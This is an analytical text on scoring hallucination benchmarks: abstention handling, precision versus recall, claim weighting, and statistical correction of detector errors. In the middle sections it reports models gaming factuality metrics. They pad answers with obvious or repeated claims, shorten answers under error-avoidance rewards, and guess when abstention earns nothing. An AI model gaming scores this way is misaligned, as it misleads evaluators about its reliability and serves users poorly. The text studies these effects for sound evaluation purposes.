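The detector returns a list of verdicts for each response, and the benchmark combines thousands of these lists into a few numbers. Scoring formulas differ in how they treat models that decline to answer, write very little or repeat themselves, so two reasonable formulas can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### HALoGEN's three scores

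Ravichander and colleagues compute three scores for each task. Let $R(y) = 1$ if the model answers the prompt and $0$ if it abstains. For an answer $y$, let $f(y)$ be its hallucination rate, the share of the claims in $D(y)$ that $V$ marks as not supported.

The response ratio is the average of $R(y)$ over all prompts. The hallucination score is the average of $f(y)$ over only the prompts that the model answers. The utility score is the average of $g(y)$ over all prompts, where

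$$g(y) = \begin{cases} R(y)\,(1 - f(y)) & \text{if the task calls for an answer} \\ 1 - R(y) & \text{if the task calls for a refusal} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that a model receives four requests for biographies and declines one of them.

| Response | Claims | Unsupported | $f(y)$ | $g(y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| D | abstains | | | 0 |

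The response ratio is 3/4 = 0.75, the hallucination score is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.60)/3 = 0.30, and the utility score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0)/4 = 0.525. If the same four prompts had called for a refusal, the utility score would be 0.25, because only response D would count as correct.

On tasks that call for an answer, utility equals the response ratio times one minus the hallucination score, here 0.75 × 0.70. An abstention gets a utility of zero, the same as a response in which every claim is false. The hallucination score excludes abstentions.

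This difference changes how real models rank. On biographies, Llama-2 70B answered 65% of the prompts with a hallucination score of 34%, while Llama-2 7B answered 95% with a hallucination score of 51%. The larger model is clearly better by hallucination score but slightly worse by utility, at 0.43 against 0.47. Someone who would rather have no biography than one that is half wrong should still prefer the larger model.

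### Averaging over responses or pooling the claims

The hallucination score of 0.30 in the example gives responses A, B and C equal weight. Pooling all the claims gives 8 unsupported out of 45, or 18%. Response C has a third of the weight in the average but only a ninth of the pooled claims.

A model's score can be the average of its per-response scores, which describes a typical response, or the rate over all claims pooled together, which describes a typical claim. Pooling lets a few long responses dominate the result. Averaging makes very short responses count for a lot, since a response with a single claim scores either 0 or 1. FActScore and HALoGEN both average over responses.

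HALoGEN also averages over tasks, weighting each equally. GPT-4's average hallucination score on the six tasks that call for an answer is 29%, mostly because of the yes/no questions (86%) and the counting questions (63%). The other four tasks average only 6%, so 29% is far too high an estimate for a programmer or an editor.

### Good scores for unhelpful models

Alpaca 7B, a small open model from 2023, has a hallucination score of 0% on the code task. Its utility score of 0.96 ties with GPT-4's for the highest of the 14 models. But Ravichander and colleagues note that Alpaca seldom writes useful programs. The name "utility" is misleading on this task because the detector checks only whether imported packages exist, so a program can do nothing useful and still contain no hallucinations.

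Alpaca also has the highest utility score on scientific references, 0.97, because this task calls for refusals and it answered only 3% of the prompts. When it did answer, 72% of its references were not in the index. GPT-4 scored only 0.52, though just 33% of its references were missing. A program that refused every request would score 1.0 on all three refusal tasks, above GPT-4's average of 0.71. The refusal scores are therefore meaningful only alongside scores on tasks where refusing is a failure.

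On prompts about impossible meetings, the hallucination score can't distinguish between models. Ravichander and colleagues count every response that fails to decline as a hallucination and average the score over only those responses, so it is 1.0 by definition for all 14 models. The models differ only in their response ratio, which is the share of these prompts they don't decline. It ranges from almost zero for GPT-4 to 87% for Alpaca.

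Even so, each model's average over the three refusal tasks includes this constant, which raises GPT-4's average hallucination score from 49% to 66% and Alpaca's from about 82% to 88%. The gap between them shrinks from about 33 points to 22.

### What precision alone rewards

Factual precision, which is one minus the hallucination score, improves when a model declines hard prompts. On the hand-checked biographies, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT 42.5%, but ChatGPT declined many more prompts. If each refusal counts as zero, the scores are 50.0% and 42.3%, and about half of ChatGPT's lead disappears. Readers need to know how much of the lead comes from declining, even if zero isn't the right score for a refusal.

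Precision also favours short answers. Min and colleagues found that the later parts of a biography were much less accurate than the earlier parts for all three systems they studied. They suggest that biographies usually begin with facts common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and that early errors lead to later ones. A model could therefore raise its score by stopping after a few sentences.

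Models with similar precision can produce very different numbers of true and false claims. Two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of around 40%, but Alpaca wrote about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Alpaca therefore produced roughly 7 true claims and 10 false ones per biography, while Vicuna produced 18 true and 27 false. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score, which would at least make such differences visible.

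A model can also raise its precision by making obvious or repeated claims. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019, to write such biographies in two styles. One style used vague statements true of almost anyone. The other repeated the safest facts in different words and listed several alternatives for uncertain ones.

| Model and style | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
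|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, normal | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored far higher when it made obvious claims than Mistral did when it wrote normal biographies. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact before it can repeat it.

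Core is Jiang and colleagues' remedy, a filter between decomposition and detection. It never keeps two claims if one entails the other, which removes repetition. It also gives each claim $c$ a weight,

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{trivial claims})$$

where the trivial claims are statements such as "Varholm is a person" and "Varholm exists". A small language model estimates the probability. A claim that is almost certain given the trivial ones has a weight near zero, while "Varholm won the Brandt Medal" has a large weight. Core then selects the compatible claims with the highest total weight, and the detector checks only those.

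The weights also penalize a model for hedging by listing every possibility. If a response says that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting it into two claims gives a precision of 50%. Core selects the combined claim because it is more informative, which lowers the score to 0%.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies, then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but not when Core filtered the claims. Core doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer or answering briefly, and a response whose only claim is informative and true still scores 100%.

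These were deliberate attempts to game the score, but ordinary training can have a similar effect. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewarded a model for avoiding errors, and the model often learned to give brief, uninformative answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), training on precision alone raised precision by 24.7 points and also increased the number of supported facts. But the trained model won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model, apparently because some facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept almost all of the gain in precision.

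### Adding recall with F1@K

One way to discourage short answers is to measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that a response includes. For an open question, nobody can list all the relevant facts. Wei, Yang and colleagues, who developed SAFE, therefore assume an ideal number of supported facts, $K$. *VERISCORE* (2024) adopts their measure, F1@K. If a response has $n$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, then

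$$P = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

and the score is zero if $S = 0$. The last formula is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. When $S$ is at most $K$, it simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{n + K}$$

Suppose that one response has 10 claims, all supported, and another has 60 claims, 45 of them supported.

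| | Precision | F1 at $K = 64$ | F1 at $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 supported | 1.00 | 20/74 ≈ 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 45 of 60 supported | 0.75 | 90/124 ≈ 0.73 | 0.86 |

The longer response scores much higher than the shorter one at $K = 64` but lower at $K = 10$. The order reverses at about $K = 13$, so the ranking depends on how much detail the designers think an answer should have. For each domain, *VERISCORE* sets $K$ to the median number of claims per response across all the tested models. This avoids an arbitrary choice but makes each model's score depend on which other models are tested. Adding several long-winded models would raise $K$ and lower the recall of models that give short responses.

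F1@K also encourages guessing. Suppose that a response still has fewer than $K$ supported claims, and the model considers adding one that is true with probability $p$. The expected score rises if

$$\frac{2(S + p)}{n + 1 + K} > \frac{2S}{n + K}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{S}{n + K} = \frac{F_1@K}{2}$$

Because F1@K is never more than 1, adding a claim that is more likely to be true than false always helps a response with fewer than $K$ supported claims. At $K = 64$, the 60-claim response would gain from any claim with more than a 36% chance of being true, and the 10-claim response from any with more than a 14% chance. Once a response has $K$ supported claims, a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already there.

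*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model to maximize recall, by rewarding it for covering a list of required points, made its responses more complete but also longer, with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, the trained model won 10.6% of comparisons with the original model. When the reward also required each part of the response to be necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 68.0%.

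### Checking for omitted facts

F1@K with a fixed $K$ counts the supported facts in a response but does not account for which facts they are. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she regained her place and became queen. Adding ten supported facts about her childhood would raise the biography's F1@K without filling this gap.

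The alternative is to compile a list of reference facts and count how many of them the response covers. If the prompt supplies the claims that the response must include, as in some tasks in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), $K$ is the number of those claims. For open questions, somebody has to build the list. *VeriFact* (2025) builds lists for FactBench's prompts by collecting answers from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and keeping every supported fact. The lists average 71 facts. However, they leave out any fact that all four models omit, and any of the four would have an advantage if tested, because the lists already include its own supported facts.

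Matching the response to the list is also difficult, because a reference fact may follow only from several claims together. According to *LongRecall* (2025), any subset of the claims could in principle cover a given fact. A response with 35 claims has about 34 billion subsets, so a practical method has to narrow the search.

Low recall doesn't necessarily mean a poor answer. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to answer open questions in a paragraph. The answers covered only 24% of the facts that GPT-4o had extracted from the source documents. A paragraph can't hold everything in those documents, so this figure mostly reflects the length of the answer.

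### Weighting claims by importance

A list of reference facts is more useful if it separates essential facts from minor ones, and the same is true of the claims in a response. If claim $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the source supports it and 0 otherwise, the weighted precision is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The biography of Ines Varholm, the invented botanist, had seven claims, and the source supported all except the birth year and the medal. With equal weights, the precision is 5/7, or 71%. If the claim about the medal counts three times as much as each of the others, precision falls to 5/9, or 56%. If the claim about her profession gets the triple weight instead, precision rises to 7/9, or 78%.

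Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues tested how much equal weighting matters. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then write two altered versions of each answer, one that left out the most important piece of information and one that made it false. In one example, the false version changes Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux and leaves the rest of the paragraph the same.

GPT-4o also labeled each claim as vital, okay or less important. "Vital precision" in the table is the precision of the vital claims only, and "vital recall" is the share of vital reference facts that the answer covers. The figures are for questions with a single right answer.

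| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

FActScore fell by only 6 points when the answer to the question was wrong and did not fall when the answer was missing. The measures based on vital claims changed much more. But the strictest one, in the last row, also flagged 45% of the original answers, so it is a poor test of whether a particular answer has a serious error.

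The weights work less well for open questions. In a biography, for example, it isn't obvious whether a person's birthplace matters more than their occupation. GPT-4o labelled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical open answer as vital, and falsifying the key fact lowered vital precision only from 82.7% to 75.4%. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the same model chose which fact to alter and which claims were vital.

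Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues do not specify where numerical weights should come from. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes weighting reference facts by relevance and salience, but somebody still has to decide how much more a relevant fact should count. It seems best to also publish the unweighted score, so that readers can see how much the weights change the result.

### Scoring "I don't know"

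FActScore and HALoGEN's hallucination score do not penalize abstention, but F1@K gives it a score of zero, as does HALoGEN's utility score on tasks that call for an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that giving abstention no credit is one reason models still hallucinate. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average by answering, so even a wild guess is at least as good as abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, one that guesses whenever it is unsure gets a higher score than one that abstains.

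Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. They conclude that new hallucination benchmarks will have little effect as long as developers compete mainly on tests that reward guessing.

They propose adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions for existing tests. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Answering is then worthwhile if

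$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

A wrong answer loses 1 point when $t = 0.5$ and 9 points when $t = 0.9$. (For $t = 0.75$ the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) Some school exams and earlier hallucination research have used such penalties, so the new element is mainly stating the target in the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the penalty, heavy penalties favor cautious models and light ones favor models that guess more, so the designers' choice of penalty decides which model wins. A model that is told the penalty can adapt to any of them.

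The proposal is for questions with one answer. Kalai and colleagues say that their framework could count a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, but that it would also be natural to consider degrees of error. The all-or-nothing rule would be very harsh. A response with 35 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, has only a 49% chance of containing no errors, so the model should decline to write it even at $t = 0.5$.

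Applying the penalty to each claim is more reasonable. The score of a response is then

$$S - \frac{t}{1-t}\,(n - S)$$

and a model gains from including exactly those claims that it is more than $t$ confident about. At $t = 0.5$, the response with 45 of 60 claims supported scores 45 − 15 = 30 and the response with 10 of 10 scores 10. At $t = 0.9$, the longer one scores 45 − 135 = −90. The order reverses at $t = 0.7$, because the longer response has 50 more claims and 35 of those, or 70%, are supported. Unlike $K$, the value of $t$ has a clear meaning for users, as the lowest level of reliability at which they would still want a claim.

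This version would reward padding even more than FActScore does, because every obvious claim adds nearly a full point. The benchmark would therefore need a filter such as Core or a limit on the number of claims. The score also cannot distinguish a model that leaves out a birth year because it is unsure from one that just didn't mention it, although only the first shows good judgement.

A more basic objection is that the argument about guessing shows what would maximise a score, but developers may not train their models to do that. Kalai and colleagues support the argument with a proof and a survey of benchmarks, but they do not test it by retraining a model under different scoring. The training studies on long answers make the argument more plausible, since models in those studies changed their behaviour to suit the reward.

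Models may also fail to follow a stated confidence target. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training with penalties of this form gives a model little direct signal for distinguishing between targets. The paper reports that carefully scheduling the targets during training solved this for one model, so the difficulty is probably not permanent. For now, a benchmark that adds the instruction may partly measure whether a model has had such training.

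Finally, penalties magnify the detector's mistakes. At $t = 0.9$, wrongly rejecting one true claim turns a gain of 1 point into a loss of 9. If a response has 20 true claims and the detector wrongly rejects two of them, the response's score falls from 20 to 0.

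## How far do detector errors change the reported hallucination rate?

The effect of a detector's errors on the reported hallucination rate depends on how often the tested model hallucinates. A detector that judges more than 90% of claims correctly can triple the reported rate for a model that rarely hallucinates, while barely changing it for one that hallucinates often.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

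Let $p$ be the true hallucination rate and $q$ the rate that the benchmark reports. The detector flags a share of the unsupported claims equal to its sensitivity and a share of the supported claims equal to one minus its specificity, so

$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93, and 30 of a model's 1,000 claims are unsupported. The detector flags 27 of those 30, but it also flags about 68 of the 970 supported claims, so the benchmark reports a hallucination rate of 9.5% instead of 3%. Over 70% of the flags are false alarms. If 400 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported, the detector flags 360 of them and 42 of the 600 supported claims, and the benchmark reports 40.2%.

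| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% |
| 1% | 7.8% |
| 3% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 23.6% |
| 40% | 40.2% |
| 60% | 56.8% |

With this detector, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below about 41% and too low when it is above. The errors also make models look more alike. A model with a true rate of 4% hallucinates twice as often as one with 2%, but their reported rates are 10.3% and 8.7%.

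False alarms matter more as models improve. A specificity of 0.93 was probably good enough for ChatGPT's biographies in 2023, when about 42% of the claims failed the human check. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, and at that rate a detector with the same specificity would produce false alarms that far outnumber the real hallucinations.

### Correcting the reported rate

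Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for reporting such judges' scores in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). (They count correct answers as positives, so their "sensitivity" is what this section calls specificity, and vice versa.) For the reported 9.5%, the estimator gives (0.095 − 0.07)/0.83, or about 3%, which is the true rate.

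The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, measures how well the detector separates supported claims from unsupported ones. If the detector flags both equally often, $J$ is zero and no correction is possible. If $J$ is 0.2, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

Even with a good detector, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity when hallucinations are rare. For a reported rate of 9.5% and a sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected rate is 0.6% if the specificity is 0.91, 3.0% if it is 0.93, and 5.3% if it is 0.95. Sensitivity matters less. At a specificity of 0.93, raising it from 0.80 to 1.00 only lowers the corrected rate from 3.4% to 2.7%. The correction can also produce a negative rate, such as −2.4% for a reported rate of 5% with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93. This means that the specificity is wrong for these claims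 or that the sample was unusual.

### What 91% agreement could mean for a reported 3%

A low reported rate means false alarms are rare, since each one adds to the rate, but the detector may still miss hallucinations. On HALoGEN's summarisation task, for example, Ravichander and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 3% for GPT-4, and their detector agreed with human annotators on 91 of 100 claims.

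Suppose that those 100 claims had been a representative sample of GPT-4's. The detector would have flagged about 3 of them and passed 97. If $F$ of the 3 flags were false alarms, the other $9 - F$ disagreements must have been misses. The number of unsupported claims is then

$$3 - F + (9 - F) = 12 - 2F$$

| False alarms | Misses | True rate | Share of hallucinations that the detector caught |
|---|---|---|---|
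| 0 | 9 | 12% | 3 of 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 10% | 2 of 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 8% | 1 of 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 6% | 0 of 6 |

So the true hallucination rate would be between 6% and 12%, at least double the reported one. The agreement rate is uncertain because the sample is small. If the actual agreement rate were 95%, the same calculation would give a hallucination rate of 2% to 8%, and if it were 84%, 13% to 19%.

This example doesn't give a corrected figure for HALoGEN, because Ravichander and colleagues don't report which models the 100 claims came from or whether they oversampled flagged claims. If the sample covered all 14 models, most of the disagreements may have involved the weaker ones, and 3% could be about right for GPT-4. The example only shows that 91% agreement is too low, on its own, to confirm a rate of 3%.

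### Wrong verdicts that cancel

In FActScore's tests on ChatGPT's biographies, the false alarms and misses of one detector largely cancelled. Min and colleagues don't publish the number of each error, but their F1 scores allow a rough estimate. For the verdict "not supported",

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly flagged claims}}{\text{flagged claims} + \text{unsupported claims}}$$

Human annotators rejected about 417 of every 1,000 claims in ChatGPT's biographies. The Llama detector with the word check flagged 413 and had an F1 of 0.705, which implies that about 293 of its flags were correct. The table compares this detector with the one that used ChatGPT and retrieved passages.

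| Per 1,000 claims | Llama with word check | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 293 | 307 |
| False alarms | 120 | 42 |
| Misses | 124 | 110 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 244 | 152 |
| Error in the overall score | 0.4 points | 6.8 points |

The counts are approximate because F1 pools all claims, while the overall score averages over biographies. Still, the detector whose average was nearly exact got about a quarter of its verdicts wrong. The other detector is the better choice for deciding which sentences to delete from a biography.

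The cancellation was also partly luck, because it depends on the true hallucination rate. A detector whose errors cancel for one model will generally give the wrong rate for a model that hallucinates more or less often.

### When the errors differ between models

If a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model, and $J$ is positive, its errors can't change the ranking. The reported rate rises with the true rate, so the models will be in the right order if the sample is large enough.

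But the error rates often differ from one model to another. By the same method, the Llama detector with the word check caught about 84% of InstructGPT's unsupported claims and only 70% of ChatGPT's, perhaps because InstructGPT's errors were more obvious. The reported hallucination rate for InstructGPT was 58.9%, close to the human figure of 57.5%. Correcting it with the detector's error rates on ChatGPT would raise it to about 77%.

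Detector errors can also reverse a ranking. Without the word check, the Llama detector scored ChatGPT about 4 points above PerplexityAI, while human annotators scored ChatGPT 13 points below. The detector's errors almost cancelled out for PerplexityAI, but it accepted far too many of ChatGPT's false claims as true.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

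| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The raw verdicts wrongly ranked Qwen ahead of the other model, and correcting both models with the same error rates made the mistake worse. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. Raw verdicts from a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Qwen ahead, even though Gemma is closely related to the other model.

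Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ for each model and reporting the difference. A large difference is a clear sign that applying the same correction to both models can mislead, but a small one doesn't rule this out. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically tied, the difference in $J$ was consistent with zero for both judges. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded a tie.

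### Adding the errors of decomposition

The correction recovers the hallucination rate among the claims the detector received, which may differ from the rate in the responses. Suppose that some responses contain 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported. The decomposition engine omits 10 of the unsupported claims, rewrites another 10 as supported claims, and adds 30 unsupported claims that aren't in the responses. The detector again has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93.

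| | Unsupported | Supported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the responses | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Claims that reach the detector | 110 | 910 | 10.8% |
| Claims that the detector flags | 99 | 64 | 16.0% of those it receives |

Applying the correction to 16.0% gives 10.8%, which still includes the decomposition errors. Their net effect is small here because they partly cancel. However, only 80 of the 100 real hallucinations reach the detector, which flags 72 of them, so the sensitivity of the whole process is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. Another 27 flags are for claims that the model never made.

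Validation studies usually miss errors in claim extraction. Min and colleagues calculated F1 on claims that people had already corrected, and Ravichander and colleagues validated their detector on claims extracted by the decomposition engine. Ravichander and colleagues also discarded claims that the engine had garbled when they studied the causes of hallucinations in summaries, but they don't say how many. A better test would have annotators read whole responses and list the errors themselves, then compare their list with the benchmark's.

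### How many independent claims are there?

A benchmark may check thousands of claims, but claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong. Statisticians often approximate the effect by multiplying the variance of the estimated rate by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of claims per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between claims in the same group.

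HalluHard samples at most five claims from each response. With 100 three-turn conversations, that gives up to 1,500 claims per subject, which Fan and colleagues consider enough for a reliable estimate. But the turns aren't independent. Of the 166 incorrect references GPT-5.2 gave in its first responses to research questions, 34 appeared again later in the conversation, so the same incorrect reference can be counted two or three times.

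Fan and colleagues don't report $\rho$. If it were 0.2, then with 15 claims per conversation the variance would be 3.8 times as large, and the 1,500 claims would give as much information as about 395 independent ones. For a hallucination rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error would grow from ±2.3 to ±4.5 percentage points.

That could change how we interpret some results. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 28.8% of claims with low reasoning effort and 33.5% with medium effort. If the claims were independent, the margin of error on this 4.7-point difference would be about ±3.4 points, and medium effort would look worse. With $\rho = 0.2$, the margin would be about ±6.5 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Comparing the two settings question by question might narrow the margin, because both were tested on the same opening questions.

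The limit of five claims per response is sensible because more claims from the same conversation add less information than claims from a new one. With $\rho = 0.2$, taking five claims from each of 300 separate conversations would give a margin of ±3.1 points for the same number of checks. Designers who don't want to estimate $\rho$ can resample whole conversations with replacement many times, recalculate the rate each time, and calculate the margin from the spread of the results.

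Validation sets have the same problem on a smaller scale. Fan and colleagues validated their judge on research questions using about 120 claims from only ten responses. If the judge's errors also had a correlation of 0.2 within a response, the margin of error on its 87.9% agreement would be about ±10 points rather than ±6.

### How many human labels does the correction need?

Uncertainty about the detector's error rates carries over into the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which in the terms used here is

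$$\text{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + p^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_u} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_s}\right]$$

where $Se$ and $Sp$ are sensitivity and specificity, $n$ is the number of claims that the detector judged, and $m_u$ and $m_s$ are the numbers of unsupported and supported claims in the human-labelled sample.

Suppose people label 100 independent claims and find 10 unsupported. The detector flags 9 of those 10 and passes 84 of the 90 supported claims. If it flags 15% of the claims in a very large test set, the corrected hallucination rate is 10%, with a margin of about ±6 points. With 1,000 labelled claims, the margin would be about ±2 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so when hallucinations are rare, extra labels are most useful on supported claims.

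A margin of ±6 points is no better than the ±5.9 from the 100 human labels alone, which give an estimate of 10%. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction improves on human labels alone, assuming an unlimited test set. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%, 93% when it is 10%, and 97% when it is 3%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, met the condition, although the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Automatic checking is still useful for finding individual errors, but for estimating a low overall rate, it is hard to improve on a small random sample checked by people.

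### Combining human and automatic labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of label. The detector judges every claim, people label a random sample, and the estimate is

$$\hat p = \text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{detector's rate on all claims} - \text{detector's rate in the sample})$$

Suppose that people find 12 unsupported claims in a sample of 100, while the detector flags 18% of the sample and 15% of all claims. The sample seems to contain more hallucinations than the full set, so the estimate should be lower than 12%. With $\lambda = 1$, as in the original method, the estimate is 12 + (15 − 18) = 9%.

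A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance. According to Fiedler, the best value is about $p(1-p)J / [q(1-q)]$, which is 0.59 when $p$ is 10% and $q$ is 15%. The estimate is then 10.2%. As $J$ approaches zero, so does $\lambda$, and the method relies increasingly on the human labels instead of dividing by a tiny number.

For the same detector, a true rate of 10% and 100 labelled claims, the margins compare as follows.

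| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±6.0 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best $\lambda$ | ±4.2 points |

With the detector, the 100 labels give an estimate as precise as about 196 labels would give alone. The gain is much smaller with a weak judge. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between models' answers. If its errors were balanced, adding its judgments to 100 human labels would give the precision of about 116. The paper proposes filtering out the comparisons on which the judge and people are likely to disagree.

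*Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that with very few human labels, the method sometimes did worse than using those labels alone. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) proposes versions for judges that give discrete verdicts such as yes or no. Most versions also assume that earlier results don't influence which items people label next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this assumption for rankings.

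Researchers disagree about which correction is safer. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, it remains valid when the human-labelled set and the test set have different hallucination rates, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Fiedler prefers PPI++ because the judge's error rates often differ between models. In the biology test, only PPI++ put Gemma ahead, although it overestimated the lead at 14.9 points.

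Fiedler's concern seems more serious for benchmarks that rank models, because the Llama detector treated InstructGPT and ChatGPT so differently. The safest design is probably to label a random sample of each model's claims and use PPI++. Lee and colleagues' approach suits a developer who tests one model repeatedly on new prompts. These studies mostly corrected accuracy scores and win rates rather than rates of hallucinated claims, so a factuality benchmark would also have to account for multiple claims from the same response.

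### What a benchmark should publish

Fiedler's checklist for reports that use model judges asks for the judge's sensitivity, specificity and $J$, with confidence intervals, and for a clear statement of whether the scores are raw or corrected. For a factuality benchmark, readers need the following for each model and task:

- the number of human-labelled claims that were flagged and unsupported, flagged and supported, passed and unsupported, and passed and supported
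- how the designers chose those claims, and how many responses they came from
- how many claims the decomposition engine omitted, altered or invented in a sample of whole responses
- the verdict on every claim, with an identifier for its response, so that readers can resample whole responses

The labels needn't be expensive. Labeling 100 claims for each of HALoGEN's 14 models on each of its nine tasks would take 12,600 labels. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for a biography of 26 to 41 claims, which suggests a total of $1,200 to $1,900. The cost would be higher if every claim came from a different response, because annotators would have to read a new source each time.

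## What can summarisation and other tasks with a supplied source measure?

If a prompt contains an article and asks for a summary, the article is also the knowledge source. It is complete by definition, because anything it leaves out counts as unsupported. The detector doesn't need to search for evidence, and its verdicts don't go out of date because the article never changes. Designers can also use articles about events that happened after the model's training ended.

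However, the score measures fidelity to the source, not truth. If the encyclopaedia entry on Ines Varholm gave the wrong birth year, a summary that repeated it would pass, and one that corrected it would be marked as a hallucination. Models can also be better at faithfulness than at factual accuracy, or the reverse. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, scored 37 models separately on the two, and most were better at avoiding unfaithful output than factual errors.

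### Misread facts and added facts

A summary can misread the article (an intrinsic hallucination) or add a fact from outside it (an extrinsic one). To see which is more common, Ravichander and colleagues took claims that their detector had flagged in summaries from their ten better models, those with a utility score of at least 0.85. After discarding garbled and ambiguous claims, they classified 100 by hand. The model had misread the article in 83% of these and brought in an outside fact in 17%. Misreadings often involved the wrong person or thing, or the wrong action.

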